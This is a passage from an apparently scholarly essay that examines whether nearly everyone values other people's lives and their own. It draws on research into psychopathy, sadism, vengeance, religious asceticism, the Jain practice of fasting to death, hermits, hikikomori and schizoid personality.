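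People can also value some lives more than others without disvaluing any. In *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, American students rated how much they valued various kinds of people, from orphans and nuns to terrorists. Their ratings predicted very well which of two people British students would save. The ratings also predicted Chinese students' choices involving groups rather than individuals, once the researchers allowed for a strong tendency to do nothing. A student who saves a nun rather than a convict values the nun's life more, but she might still save the convict if he were the only one in danger.

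Soldiers may also value an enemy's life and still try to take it. At Christmas 1914, British and German soldiers climbed out of their trenches, swapped cigarettes and helped to bury each other's dead. Within days or weeks most of them were fighting again. Many had been glad of an excuse not to kill, but winning the war, obeying orders and staying alive evidently mattered more to them than the enemy's life.

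This defence works badly for Battalion 101. The villagers threatened nobody, and the purpose of the operation was to kill them. Browning thought that the policemen killed mainly from conformity and deference to authority. If so, many of them did not disvalue their victims' lives, but they valued a child's life so little that the embarrassment of looking weak in front of other men outweighed it. Another historian, Daniel Goldhagen, argued that the policemen shared a murderous hatred of Jews, which would mean that they did disvalue their victims' lives.

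Vengeance is a clearer case of disvaluing a life, because the avenger wants his enemy dead and would be disappointed if the enemy escaped. In societies where people consider vengeance a duty, he may be a typical member and a loving father. So the claim that nearly everyone values everybody's life is false, and would be even if no one had psychopathy.

### Refusing to kill and wanting to protect

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith described a man who learns that an earthquake has killed a great many people in a country he has never visited. The man says how sad it is, carries on with his day and sleeps well, but he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Smith nevertheless thought that the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger.

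Refusing to kill strangers is therefore weak evidence of wanting them to live. The man may refuse because he believes murder is wrong, because he couldn't bear to think of himself as a murderer, or because he fears prison. Smith attributed the refusal to reason and conscience because he thought benevolence was too weak to overcome self-love. Common moral rules also require much more restraint than help. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, both Russian and Western participants judged harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions. Awad and colleagues note that every culture forbids some kinds of killing, but a prohibition on murder can be universal without everyone caring about the people it protects.

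Someone who won't kill to save lives can still care about those lives. About a fifth of the people in Awad's survey would have left the trolley on course to hit five workers, but many of these respondents would probably have shouted a warning or run to pull the workers off the track.

A better test of whether someone values strangers' lives is whether he protects them when it takes only a small sacrifice and nobody would blame him for staying out of it. People do fairly well when the stranger is in front of them. Most would pull a drowning child out of a pond, and Aquinas was right that they set lost travellers on the right road. They do much worse when they know of the stranger only as a statistic, even if helping takes the same sacrifice. This suggests that most people are ready to care about whichever strangers they happen to meet, but lack a lasting care for strangers in general.

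The evidence therefore supports the weakest of the four claims, that nearly everyone values the lives of some others. Concern for one's own group is a moral ideal almost everywhere and a common motive, but nobody has shown that 95% of people feel it for members they have never met. This concern also weakens as the group grows. Most people would rather not hurt a stranger, and many will help one they can see, but the businessman who sleeps soundly after the earthquake is more typical than exceptional.

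## Psychopathy: who lacks concern for others, and how completely

An exception to the claim that nearly everyone values the lives of some others would be a person who values nobody else's life for its own sake. A man who sleeps soundly after an earthquake abroad but would grieve for his own child is not an exception. People with psychopathy, who typically have little empathy or guilt, are the most likely exceptions. Whether they refute the claim at the 95% threshold depends on how common psychopathy is and how completely people who have it lack concern for others.

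### What the checklist measures

The modern idea of psychopathy comes largely from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), he described patients who were charming and seemed perfectly sane, but who lied without shame, felt little for anyone and kept ruining their own lives for no clear reason. He did not think all of them were criminals.

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare later turned this description into the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, although *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* gives 25 as the European cut-off. About half the items concern emotions and dealings with other people, such as shallow feelings, lack of remorse and manipulation. Most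 of the rest concern an impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial way of life. Because Hare developed the checklist in prisons, it also includes items such as juvenile delinquency and breaking the terms of parole.

A high total doesn't prove that someone lacks concern for others. Four of the 20 items are directly about emotional coldness: shallow feelings, callousness, lack of remorse and refusal to accept responsibility. A man who scored 0 on all four and 2 on the other 16 would total 32. Hardly anyone will have that profile, because the traits tend to go together. But many people above the cut-off will have some of the cold traits only partly. Two men who each reach 30 with full marks on 15 items may have only ten in common.

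Psychopathy is also narrower than antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis in the standard American psychiatric manual based mainly on a history of lawbreaking, deceit, aggression and irresponsibility. PsyPost's *Why violent psychopaths don't 'get' punishment* (2015) describes psychopaths as a minority within this group who have less empathy and whose violence is more often planned than provoked. In 2002, Seena Fazel and John Danesh combined surveys from 12 countries and found antisocial personality disorder in 47% of male prisoners, about two or three times the share who reach the PCL-R cut-off. A man can have a long record of theft and fighting and still be devoted to his children, so not everyone with the broader diagnosis lacks concern for others.

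### How common it is

The best estimate of how common psychopathy is in the general population comes from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), which combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 people. The results depended heavily on whom researchers tested and how.

| Samples | Share with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% |
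| Tested with the PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% |
| Tested in other ways, mostly by questionnaire | 5.4% |
| Members of the community | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Employees of certain organisations | 12.9% |

The figure for employees comes from only three samples totalling 668 people, and much of the difference between measures may reflect differences between the groups who took them. Several studies also counted people as psychopathic if they scored at least two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, that cut-off will classify about 2.3% of people as psychopathic, however kind or callous the population is.

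*Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022), a later survey by most of the same researchers, found a lower rate. It applied six definitions of psychopathy to the personality scores of 682 people and put the rate at around 0.55%, or about four people in the sample. Another threshold, for milder cases, gave 1.65%. However, psychology students recruited the participants from among their friends and relatives, and people with psychopathy may be less willing than others to answer 240 questions as a favour.

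Psychopathy is much more common in prison. Sanz-García and colleagues suggest rates of 15% to 25% for men and 10% to 12% for women, and they cite a rate of about 28% among people who have committed homicide. Rates also differ between countries; *Psychopathy to Altruism* gives 16% for male prisoners in the United States but about 8% in England and Wales. Most detailed research on psychopathy uses prisoners, because their files are available and enough of them reach the cut-off. The results may not apply to people with the same personality who have stayed out of prison.

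If 1.2% of people have psychopathy, they are too few on their own to refute the claim that people value the lives of others, even if none of them cares about anyone else. If 5.4% have it, they could refute the claim, but only if more than nine in ten of them care about no one else.

### Whether they know that harm is wrong

Someone might fail to value other people's lives because he has never grasped what is wrong with hurting them. The psychologist James Blair tested this idea in 1995 with a task that most young children can do. They usually say that talking in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair thought that people learn this difference because the sight of someone in distress normally makes them stop what they are doing. On this view, a child without that reaction would learn that hitting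 breaks a rule, but not that it would be wrong without one.

Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others in secure hospitals. As he had predicted, the psychopathic offenders failed to separate the two kinds of wrong, but he had not expected them to say that everything, including talking in class, would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to show staff how well they had learned the rules. The psychopathic offenders were also less likely than the others to mention the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

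Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and asked which would still be wrong without a rule against them. They told the prisoners that exactly half would be, which made it harder to give a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did. Levy, in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), objected that telling people how many acts belong in each group makes the task easier for anyone clever enough to spot the pattern. Intelligence did explain about half of the variation in performance, and prisoners with more of the cold emotional traits did worse.

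For *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than with their own hands, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand morality but are not moved by it.

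The title of Cima's paper is stronger than its evidence. The main group had only 14 men, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas where hurting someone would help others, the psychopathic offenders said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often. The men were asked "Would you do it?", which measures what they would choose rather than whether they think it is wrong. Tassy and colleagues, in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), found that the two can differ. Cima's experiment also didn't measure whether the men cared. The researchers inferred that they didn't from the men's crimes and flat emotions.

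Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual moral judgement (0.14), accounting for about 2% of the differences in judgement between people. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the overall figure may be too high. But fewer than one in ten participants came from prisons or psychiatric hospitals. A weak trend among students, few of whom would reach the PCL-R cut-off, might hide much more unusual moral judgement in the few people with extreme scores.

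The same researchers found a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.26) with how much people say harm matters when they judge right and wrong. Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, likewise found less concern about harm but no deficit in moral judgement. This is not really independent support, because the meta-analysis appears to have already included the same students and local residents.

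Most people with psychopathy therefore seem to know that killing is wrong, at least well enough to say so. This is little evidence of what they value, because a person can learn which acts others condemn without caring about the victims. Cardinale and Marsh, in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), argue that standard dilemmas test a grasp of abstract principles more than any response to a victim's distress.

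### Whether they can feel for others

Psychologists distinguish recognising that a person is upset from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. People with psychopathy often do well enough at recognition, but the usual view is that they lack affective empathy. In *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, 11 psychopathic prisoners did no worse overall than 18 other people at tasks that involved reading faces and feelings, although their brain activity differed.

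*Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (Meffert et al., 2013) provides evidence against this view. The researchers showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men video clips of hands touching each other, in ways that ranged from affectionate to painful. Later, they touched the participants' own hands in similar ways. Brain areas that respond when a person is touched or hurt also tend to respond when he watches it happen to someone else. When the men simply watched the clips, the response to watching was weaker in the psychopathic group. When the researchers asked both groups to try to feel what the people in the clips were feeling, the difference between the groups became much smaller.

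Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers found something similar in 2018 without using brain scans. Prisoners looked at a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a cartoon figure who could see only some of them. Most people take longer to say how many dots they see when the figure sees a different number, because they automatically track its point of view. The higher a prisoner's psychopathy score, the less the figure's view slowed him down. Prisoners with high scores could still take the figure's view when the task required it.

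But a different instruction may not help. Jean Decety and colleagues showed prisoners pictures of painful accidents. When the prisoners imagined the accident happening to themselves, the psychopathic men's brains responded much as other people's did. When they imagined it happening to someone else, the psychopathic men's brains responded weakly. Healio's *Psychopaths' brain activity indicated less concern for others' well-being* (2013) describes a separate experiment in which the psychopathic prisoners also had less activity in brain areas that researchers associate with concern for others.

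These studies are all small by the standards of brain research, and inferring feelings from a brain scan is risky. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls that inference in Meffert's study somewhat speculative. The same brain areas respond to many things besides another person's pain, and a strong response to someone's injury may reflect alarm at a possible threat rather than a desire for that person to recover.

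If Meffert and colleagues are right that people with psychopathy can feel for others when they try, then such people are capable of empathy, but it doesn't follow that they value anyone. A mother who cares about her son doesn't need to be told to mind when he cuts his hand. So a man who feels for others only when asked may be as capable of concern as most people and still not care about them.

Someone can also care about others without reacting strongly to their suffering. A surgeon who stays calm at the sight of blood may want very much for the patient to live. A weak emotional response is evidence that someone doesn't care, but we still need to know how he treats the people closest to him.

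### Whether they care about anyone

Descriptions of psychopathy usually suggest that psychopaths do not care about other people. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's summary of Cleckley's work, which appears in *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, includes "an inability to form lasting intimate relationships". Cleckley himself listed an incapacity for love among the signs of psychopathy, but added that it would be absurd to call it absolute. He thought that his patients were capable of casual fondness and that other people mattered to them to some extent, but that these feelings were always weak and rarely lasted.

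Casual fondness that fades when it becomes inconvenient probably doesn't count as valuing someone's life. But Cleckley was describing patients he knew, without a comparison group, and later researchers have mostly studied how secure people's attachments are, which is slightly different. Attachment questionnaires typically measure how comfortable a person is with closeness and how much he worries about being abandoned. Adults with psychopathic traits tend to report less secure attachments. That can mean they avoid intimacy or don't trust the people they love, and many people with insecure attachments would be heartbroken if their partner died.

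Mark Dadds and colleagues observed how young children responded to their mothers' affection. Some of the children had callous and unemotional traits, which resemble the emotional side of adult psychopathy. Each mother was asked to look her child in the eye and show, in whatever way felt natural, that she loved him. Mothers of callous children were as affectionate as the other mothers, but the callous children returned less affection and made less eye contact. They did not necessarily love their mothers less, since some may have found eye contact itself difficult. Many callous children also do not grow up to be psychopathic adults.

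Grief would be better evidence of love. Cholbi, in *Psychopaths show us that grief relies on self-love*, holds that psychopaths grieve little if at all. His main example is Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, who is barely affected by his mother's death. Cholbi finds this puzzling, because even a man who doesn't care what his mother lost by dying might be expected to mind losing her. But Meursault is fictional, and there is very little systematic research on how people with psychopathy respond to a death in the family. Prison files are a poor source, since an assessor who reads that a man didn't cry at his mother's funeral may give him a higher psychopathy score for that reason.

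The dictator game tests generosity more directly: one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman found in 2010 that prisoners with high psychopathy scores and low anxiety gave away less than other prisoners. This fits the idea that they care less about strangers. But the game involved only a few dollars and an unknown partner, so, like the games in small-scale societies, it doesn't show how much they care about family or friends.

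Even people with psychopathic traits treat some people better than others. Gervais and colleagues (2013) had American students chat in groups of three and then, without warning, play a game in which each could cooperate with or cheat the others. Students with more callous and manipulative traits were more likely to cheat people who had interrupted them, or with whom they had found nothing in common that might lead them to meet again. This selectivity could reflect real liking, but it could equally be a habit of treating useful people well. Hobbes's traders would have the same habit, so it would not be enough to show that people value the lives of others.

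None of this research identifies anyone who values nobody's life for its own sake. To identify such a person, an investigator would have to follow a man for several years, talk to the people closest to him, and see what he did when one of them fell ill and had nothing left to offer him. Such a study would very probably find some men with psychopathy who value no one in this way. Others might protect one person, perhaps a grandmother or a daughter, even if it meant a real sacrifice. Nobody knows the proportions. If half of the 1.2% cared about no one, that would be about one person in 170.

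### Indifference and cruelty

It is easy to confuse not caring whether people suffer with wanting them to. Suppose that a man weighs his own gain *g* against the effect *h* on someone else's welfare, and chooses whatever gives the highest value of

*g* + *wh*.

If *w* is positive, he cares about the other person and will give something up to help. If *w* is zero, he is indifferent. He will hurt someone for five pounds but won't pay a penny to do it, and he will be kind if it requires no sacrifice and brings him some advantage. If *w* is negative, he is a sadist, meaning that the other person's suffering is itself a benefit to him and he will give something up to cause it.

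Buckels, Jones and Paulhus tested how sadism differs from psychopathy in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). In one experiment, students competed against an opponent and could blast him with unpleasant noise, although he never did it to them. When this was easy, students with psychopathic or sadistic traits did it more than average. In another version, students first had to work through a boring task to earn the chance. Only the sadistic students were willing to do the extra work, apparently because they enjoyed hurting the opponent enough to make it worthwhile.

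Psychopathy and sadism overlap, and some offenders clearly have both. Still, the usual description of psychopathy fits someone who gives other people's welfare almost no weight much better than someone who gives it negative weight. An indifferent man is dangerous when other people are in his way, but a legal penalty or a better offer can make him leave them alone. A sadist needs stronger incentives, because they must also make up for the lost pleasure of hurting people.

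Sadists and avengers both value someone's harm, but an avenger wants a particular enemy to suffer for a particular wrong, and would be horrified to learn that he had killed the wrong man. A sadist may not mind who the victim is. Sadism also doesn't settle whether someone is an exception to the other-regarding claim. A man who enjoys humiliating strangers may love his sister, in which case *w* is negative for the strangers and positive for her. The indifferent man, who cares about no one, is the clearer exception.

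### Their own future

Many people with psychopathy look after their own lives poorly, despite their reputation for selfishness. Hare described an offender who was on his way to a party and wanted to buy beer, but realised he had left his wallet at home a few streets away. To save himself the walk, he robbed a petrol station and badly injured the attendant. The PCL-R includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals, although these traits belong mainly to the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy.

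Newman, Patterson and Kosson showed part of this problem in 1987 with a gambling game. Prisoners turned over cards one at a time, winning or losing a little money on each, and could stop whenever they liked. At first nearly every card won, but the odds grew steadily worse until every card lost. Psychopathic prisoners played longer and lost more. When the researchers made everyone wait five seconds after each card and showed them a record of recent results, the psychopathic men stopped about as early as the others.

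That result suggests a failure of attention more than a lack of self-concern, because someone who didn't care about losing would not have stopped when he had time to look. In the brain-scanning study that PsyPost describes, 12 psychopathic offenders made no more mistakes than other men when choices that used to win points began to lose points, and their brains responded more strongly to the losses. A study of 12 men playing for points can't settle the matter, but it doesn't support the idea that psychopathic people are indifferent to what happens to them.

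Cholbi's article offers a different explanation, that psychopaths lack empathy for their own past and future selves as well as for other people. Such a person would care no more about his health or prison record at sixty than about a stranger's. If so, the claims that people value their own lives and that they value the lives of others may be more closely connected than they look, because the same lack of empathy could weaken both. But someone can care little about the distant future and still strongly want to stay alive now, just as a smoker who discounts her old age still values her life.

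Cleckley thought his psychopathic patients often threatened suicide but rarely carried it out. In 2001, Verona, Patrick and Joiner studied 313 male prisoners and found that those with more of the impulsive and antisocial traits of psychopathy were more likely to have attempted suicide. Its emotional and interpersonal traits, such as coldness and manipulation, made no difference. Negative moods and poor self-control explained most of the link with antisocial traits, and both also raise the risk in people without psychopathic traits.

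*Adverse childhood events and self-harming behaviours among individuals in Ontario forensic system* found a compatible pattern for self-harm, which is not always suicidal. About 5% of the patients harmed themselves during the study period, and patients who met the criteria for psychopathy did so less often. The paper suggests that the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy may account for the low rate. This explanation is speculative, and clinicians had tested only the patients they already suspected of psychopathy.

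So the people who seem to care least about others are not especially likely to attempt suicide. We would expect this if valuing one's own life is independent of valuing the lives of others. It also fits Joiner's theory of suicide fairly well. A man who doesn't care how his family fares will not want to die because he thinks he is a burden to them, even if he has little fear of death. But a low rate of suicide attempts is weak evidence that people value their lives, since they may just not be in despair.

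### One condition or several

The division between cold and impulsive traits suggests that "psychopathy" may name several different things. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, different groups of PCL-R traits had opposite relationships with people's choices in moral dilemmas. If these relationships are real, a study that uses only total scores may miss them because they cancel out. Many researchers also distinguish primary psychopathy, which goes with low anxiety, from a secondary form that goes with high anxiety and often a history of abuse. People with the secondary form may once have cared about others but learned that not caring was safer.

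Most of the evidence also suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. The scores seem to have no gap between people who have it and people who don't, so a man who scores 29 is not a different kind of person from one who scores 30. This matters when choosing between two explanations of why psychopathy exists.

One view is that psychopathy is a disorder in which part of the mechanism that normally makes people respond to others' distress has failed, as the pancreas fails in diabetes. A second view is that psychopathy is a strategy favoured by natural selection. The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that selection could keep a small proportion of cheats in the population, much as it can maintain a mix of aggressive and peaceful animals within a species, because cheating is most successful when most people are trustworthy. She thought that some people inherit the tendency and others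 develop it in response to a harsh upbringing.

Viding and colleagues estimated in 2005, from a large sample of seven-year-old British twins, that genes account for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. But both explanations predict this, because harmful mutations are inherited too.

In 2012, Krupp and colleagues used records of violent offenders in Canada to test whether psychopathy is an evolved strategy or a breakdown in the ability to care. An evolved strategy should spare close relatives, who carry many of the same genes, whereas a breakdown should endanger them along with everyone else. Men with higher psychopathy scores had victims who were less closely related to them, which the researchers took as support for the evolved strategy. The result may also reflect opportunity, since a man who has lost touch with his family has fewer chances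 to attack them and meets more strangers.

In 2021, Pullman and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, combined the available studies of handedness and psychopathy. Left-handedness is somewhat more common among people with disorders that begin in early brain development, but they found no general excess of left-handers among people with high psychopathy scores. This counts a little against the disorder account, although a disorder could easily begin in a way that doesn't affect handedness.

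The strategy account does not easily explain Hare's offender, because selection is unlikely to favour robbing a petrol station to avoid a short walk. Many of the impulsive traits also look like defects. The account is more convincing for the cold and manipulative traits, which can bring a person money, partners and status. Even for these traits, the lack of a gap in the scores is evidence against a separate type controlled by a genetic switch. It fits better with the inherited differences of degree that Tooby and Cosmides's argument allows.

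The choice between the explanations doesn't affect the count of exceptions, because a man who cares about nobody is an exception whether or not selection favoured people like him. It matters more to someone who says that concern for others belongs to the human form of life and that people without it are defective. They can point to a failed mechanism if the disorder account is right, but if the strategy account is right, nothing has failed biologically and they need another standard. Philippa Foot could still have said that such a man's will is defective, since she was judging how well people live, not how many children they leave. Biological evidence cannot settle whether the man himself has any reason to agree with her.

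## Ascetic and solitary lives

The time people spend with others doesn't show how much they care about them. A hermit may see nobody for a month and still care about many people, while some people with psychopathy spend every day among others without caring about any of them. Ascetics and hermits may give up pleasure, company or life itself, and these are easy to confuse. A Benedictine monk gives up wealth and sex but eats with his fellow monks every day. A recluse may avoid people but still enjoy food. A Jain who fasts to death gives up life, often with many visitors present.

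Giving up pleasure is very weak evidence that someone doesn't value life, since marathon runners and new parents also put up with a lot of discomfort. Leaving the company of others counts against the claim that people value others' lives, but only if the person left because nobody else mattered to him. Ascetics who give up their lives are the most serious challenge to the claim that people value their own.

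### Hardship in the desert and the monastery

From the late third century, Christians went to live in the deserts of Egypt, Palestine and Syria, where they ate and slept little and owned almost nothing. Later Christians called them the Desert Fathers, though some were women. According to U.S. Catholic, they hoped to overcome selfishness and worldliness. They don't seem to have been trying to die. Antony, the most famous of them, reportedly lived to 105. When a visitor asked Poemen, another Desert Father, why he washed his feet while others treated their bodies harshly, he answered that monks had learned to kill their passions, not their bodies.

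Admirers collected these stories, so the stories are better evidence of what the monks were supposed to value than of what they actually valued. The church came to require hermits to follow an approved rule, partly to keep them from extreme asceticism, so some ascetics had clearly gone too far.

Early Buddhist texts describe how the Buddha nearly starved in the company of five other ascetics before deciding that the practice was useless. In *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, by tradition his first sermon, he told the same five men to avoid two extremes, devotion to sensual pleasure and "self-affliction" ("self-mortification" in Bodhi's translation, *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*). He called both ignoble and unprofitable.

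The sermon also attributes suffering to craving, including craving for pleasure, for continued existence and for "non-becoming". On this view, a monk who longs not to exist is still craving. The Buddhist monastic code includes a story about monks who meditated on the foulness of the body until they loathed their own and sought death. In response, the Buddha ruled that any monk who killed a person or encouraged someone to die would be expelled, and he taught the monks to meditate on their breathing instead. If the story is true, ascetic practice can lead people to want to die, but Buddhists have treated this as practice gone wrong.

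A Buddhist monk is also supposed to give up the craving to go on existing, which makes him harder to classify. He may look after his health for decades because he needs a body to practise and teach, and he may fully endorse doing so. In that case he seems to value his life for what it makes possible. But a monk who had reached the Buddhist ideal, which few Buddhists would claim to have done, would not be sorry to lose his life. He would be at least a partial exception to the claim that people universally value their own lives.

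### The Jain fast to death

Jainism is an Indian religion best known for its strict rule against harming any living creature. Some Jains end their lives by fasting, a practice called sallekhana or santhara. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Santhara* puts the number at about 200 people a year, all of them very old or fatally ill. India had about 4.5 million Jains at its 2011 census. If Jains die at the same rate as other Indians, roughly 7 in 1,000 a year, fewer than one Jain death in 100 happens this way.

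In 2006, a lawyer named Nikhil Soni asked a court to treat the Jain vow to fast to death as a crime. The Rajasthan High Court's judgment, *Nikhil Soni V/s Union of India & ors* (2015), reproduces a long defence of the vow by a Jain organisation. According to the organisation, a Jain may take the vow only when facing an unavoidable calamity, severe drought, old age or an incurable disease. Before taking it, he should forgive everyone, give up love as well as hatred, and discuss the decision frankly with a religious teacher. During the fast, he must not wish either to live on or to die quickly.

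The defence contrasts this with suicide, which it describes as a sudden, secret act by someone under emotional stress who wants to escape something. That fairly describes many suicidal crises, but not a calm, open request for assisted dying. The Jain still differs from a patient who makes such a request because he is not supposed to desire death. The defence also cites the ancient Jain teacher Umasvami, who defined violence as destroying life out of passion, so that a death without passion is not violent. But a person can calmly do something he knows will kill him, and for Durkheim that knowledge was enough to make it suicide.

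The conditions of the vow are better evidence of what Jains value than its label is. A healthy thirty-year-old may not take it. According to the defence, the time for the vow comes when the body no longer helps a person to live meaningfully, and dying is like moving from a rented house into one's own. So Jains seem to value life in the body for the spiritual progress it allows, which is enough to support the claim that people value their own lives. They also believe that the soul survives death, so they don't expect to stop existing.

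Many old people fasting in this way would presumably accept another healthy year if they could have one, because good health would remove their reason for fasting. Others might refuse because they had sincerely stopped wishing to live. They would usually have stopped valuing their lives only at the very end of a long life that they had valued.

An ascetic who gives up love can still value the lives of others. A mother who takes the vow is supposed to let go of her special attachment to her son, but she still holds that nobody should harm him, or an ant. If she succeeds in letting go, her concern will be spread much more evenly than most people's, though it may also be much less warm.

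Critics doubt that the fast is always voluntary. Soni alleged that families gain status from it, won't let anyone abandon it, and sometimes restrain people who want to eat by tying them to a chair or bed. Governance Now's *Ban lifted on Jain ritual of voluntary fasting to death* reports that he also objected to leaving old people without food, water or medical help. The Jain organisation replied that a gradual fast leaves plenty of time to reconsider, but this answers the objection only if people are free to change their minds. The judges made no finding about coercion. Where a family does force someone to continue, the death reflects the family's wishes and isn't evidence of how the dying person valued life.

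The court ruled against the Jains in August 2015 and ordered the state to treat the fast as suicide and prosecute those who help. It reasoned that the fast is not an essential religious practice, because Jain scriptures don't make it the only way to liberation, and that the constitutional right to life doesn't include a right to end one's life. The Supreme Court suspended the order three weeks later, as The Hindu reported. India's new criminal code, in force since 2024, has dropped the general offence of attempted suicide, but helping someone to die by suicide is still a crime.

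### Hermits and recluses

Catholic law describes hermits as people who withdraw from the world and devote their lives to "the praise of God and the salvation of the world", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *The life of a hermit*. Many of the Desert Fathers advised visitors, and National Catholic Register's *Hermits and Holiness* notes that their sayings inspired later monastic communities. Arsenius was known for avoiding people. When a monk asked him why, he said that God knew he loved them, but that he could not live with both God and men.

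*Saints’ mobility and confinement* recounts the Byzantine legend of Mary of Egypt, a repentant prostitute who lived alone in the desert for 47 years before a monk named Zosimas found her. She soon asks him how the Christian people are getting on. The legend shows that the people who told it expected a holy hermit to care about others, though it can't show what a real woman felt after so long alone.

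If a hermit prays for other people and believes it helps them, that is evidence of concern for them, whether or not it does help. But a hermit may also be thinking mainly of his own salvation. Basil of Caesarea, a fourth-century bishop who wrote rules for monks, asked whose feet a man would wash if he lived alone. Sister Laurel (2025), in *Question on Non-Canonical Hermits and the Danger of Individualism*, admits that every hermit is tempted by individualism, though she thinks solitude should include solidarity with others.

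Hermitary's *Hermits in the 1990's and 2000's* describes two surveys of modern hermits. In 1992, Karen Karper, a former nun living as a hermit in West Virginia, sent questionnaires to 84 hermits and heard from 64, all of whom seemed to want close ties with a parish or religious community. In 2001, she and her husband surveyed readers of their newsletter for hermits. Of the 122 people whose answers they analysed, 22 were married and only two lived in what they called wilderness. The Christian Science Monitor's *St. Anthony in the suburbs?* reports that only 88 of the 122 were living as hermits at the time. Both surveys probably missed the hermits who care least about other people, because somebody who wants nothing to do with anyone is unlikely to subscribe to a newsletter or return a questionnaire.

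Christopher Knight may have been indifferent to other people. In 1986, aged 20, he walked into the woods in Maine and lived there alone for 27 years, stealing food from holiday cabins. He didn't tell his parents where he was, leaving them to wonder for decades whether he was alive. That is better evidence of indifference than living alone, but he may have kept silent because he was ashamed of the thefts or unable to face anyone.

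Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 cares about nobody, and that 10% of such people avoid all company, compared with 3% of everyone else. A population of 10,000 would then include 10 recluses who care about nobody and 297 who care about somebody. Learning that someone is a recluse would raise the chance that they care about nobody from 1% to only about 3%. The true figure could be lower, because a person who values others only for what they provide has a good reason to stay near them.

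### Hikikomori and schizoid personality

Hikikomori is the Japanese name for severe social withdrawal lasting more than six months, usually spent at home without school or work. *Hikikomori*, a review of 20 years of research, cites an estimate that 1.2% of people in Japan experience it at some point. It also cites another review's range of 0.9% to 3.8%.

For *The Correlation between Enjoying Fictional Narratives and Empathy in Japanese Hikikomori* (2022), Panto, Saito and colleagues surveyed 80 people who had experienced hikikomori, or prolonged social withdrawal. Of the 78 who said how many friends they had, 55 had at least two and 17 had none. The researchers also measured empathy but had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether these people had more or less empathy than others. They recruited through clinics and support groups and excluded anyone who was still shut in, so the most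 isolated people are missing from the sample.

Other studies have found fewer social ties. *Understanding the experiences of hikikomori through the lens of the CHIME framework* cites one in which people with hikikomori averaged 9.7 out of 30 on a questionnaire about social networks. The questionnaire measures how many relatives and friends a person sees, confides in and can call on for help, but not whether the person would mind if they died.

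People with hikikomori often seem to find company painful rather than unimportant. *Autism spectrum conditions in hikikomori* suggests that some withdraw because they find dealing with others a burden, and *Hikikomori as a culturally situated expression of neurodivergence* describes withdrawal as self-protection after repeated social failures. In *Sensitivity and Attachment in an Italian Sample of Hikikomori Adolescents*, participants who were easily overstimulated were also more likely to be severely sensitive in their dealings with others. People who dread what others think of them are not indifferent to others, but they could want approval without valuing others' lives. Their behavior when a parent who brings them meals falls ill would be more informative.

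People with schizoid personality disorder are a harder case for the claim that people value others' lives, because they seem not to want company. Under the standard American psychiatric manual, a diagnosis requires at least four of seven signs, including emotional coldness, a preference for solitary activities, and neither wanting nor enjoying close relationships. Two large American surveys found rates of 3.1% and 4.9%, though others have found much lower rates. If everyone with the disorder cared about nobody, the higher rate and the 1.2% of people with psychopathy would together refute the claim at the 95% threshold.

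There is little reason to think that everyone with schizoid personality cares about nobody. One of the seven signs is having no close friends apart from parents, siblings or children, so a man can have the diagnosis and be close to his sister. But very little research has examined whether people with schizoid personality feel concern for others. The nearest evidence is about schizotypy, a related set of traits that can include flat emotions and difficulty with relationships. *Empathic accuracy in individuals with schizotypal personality traits* cites two studies that found less affective empathy in people with many such traits and two that found no difference. Even a clear deficit wouldn't settle whether they care about others, just as it doesn't for people with psychopathy.

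### Losing the fear of death

Some people say they no longer fear death. This may mean that they value life less, or only that they are less afraid of its end. If they still take their medicine, make plans and want to finish what they have started, they probably value their lives as much as before.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we never exist at the same time as our death. He still thought life was worthwhile, and that understanding this about death made life more enjoyable by removing the longing for immortality.

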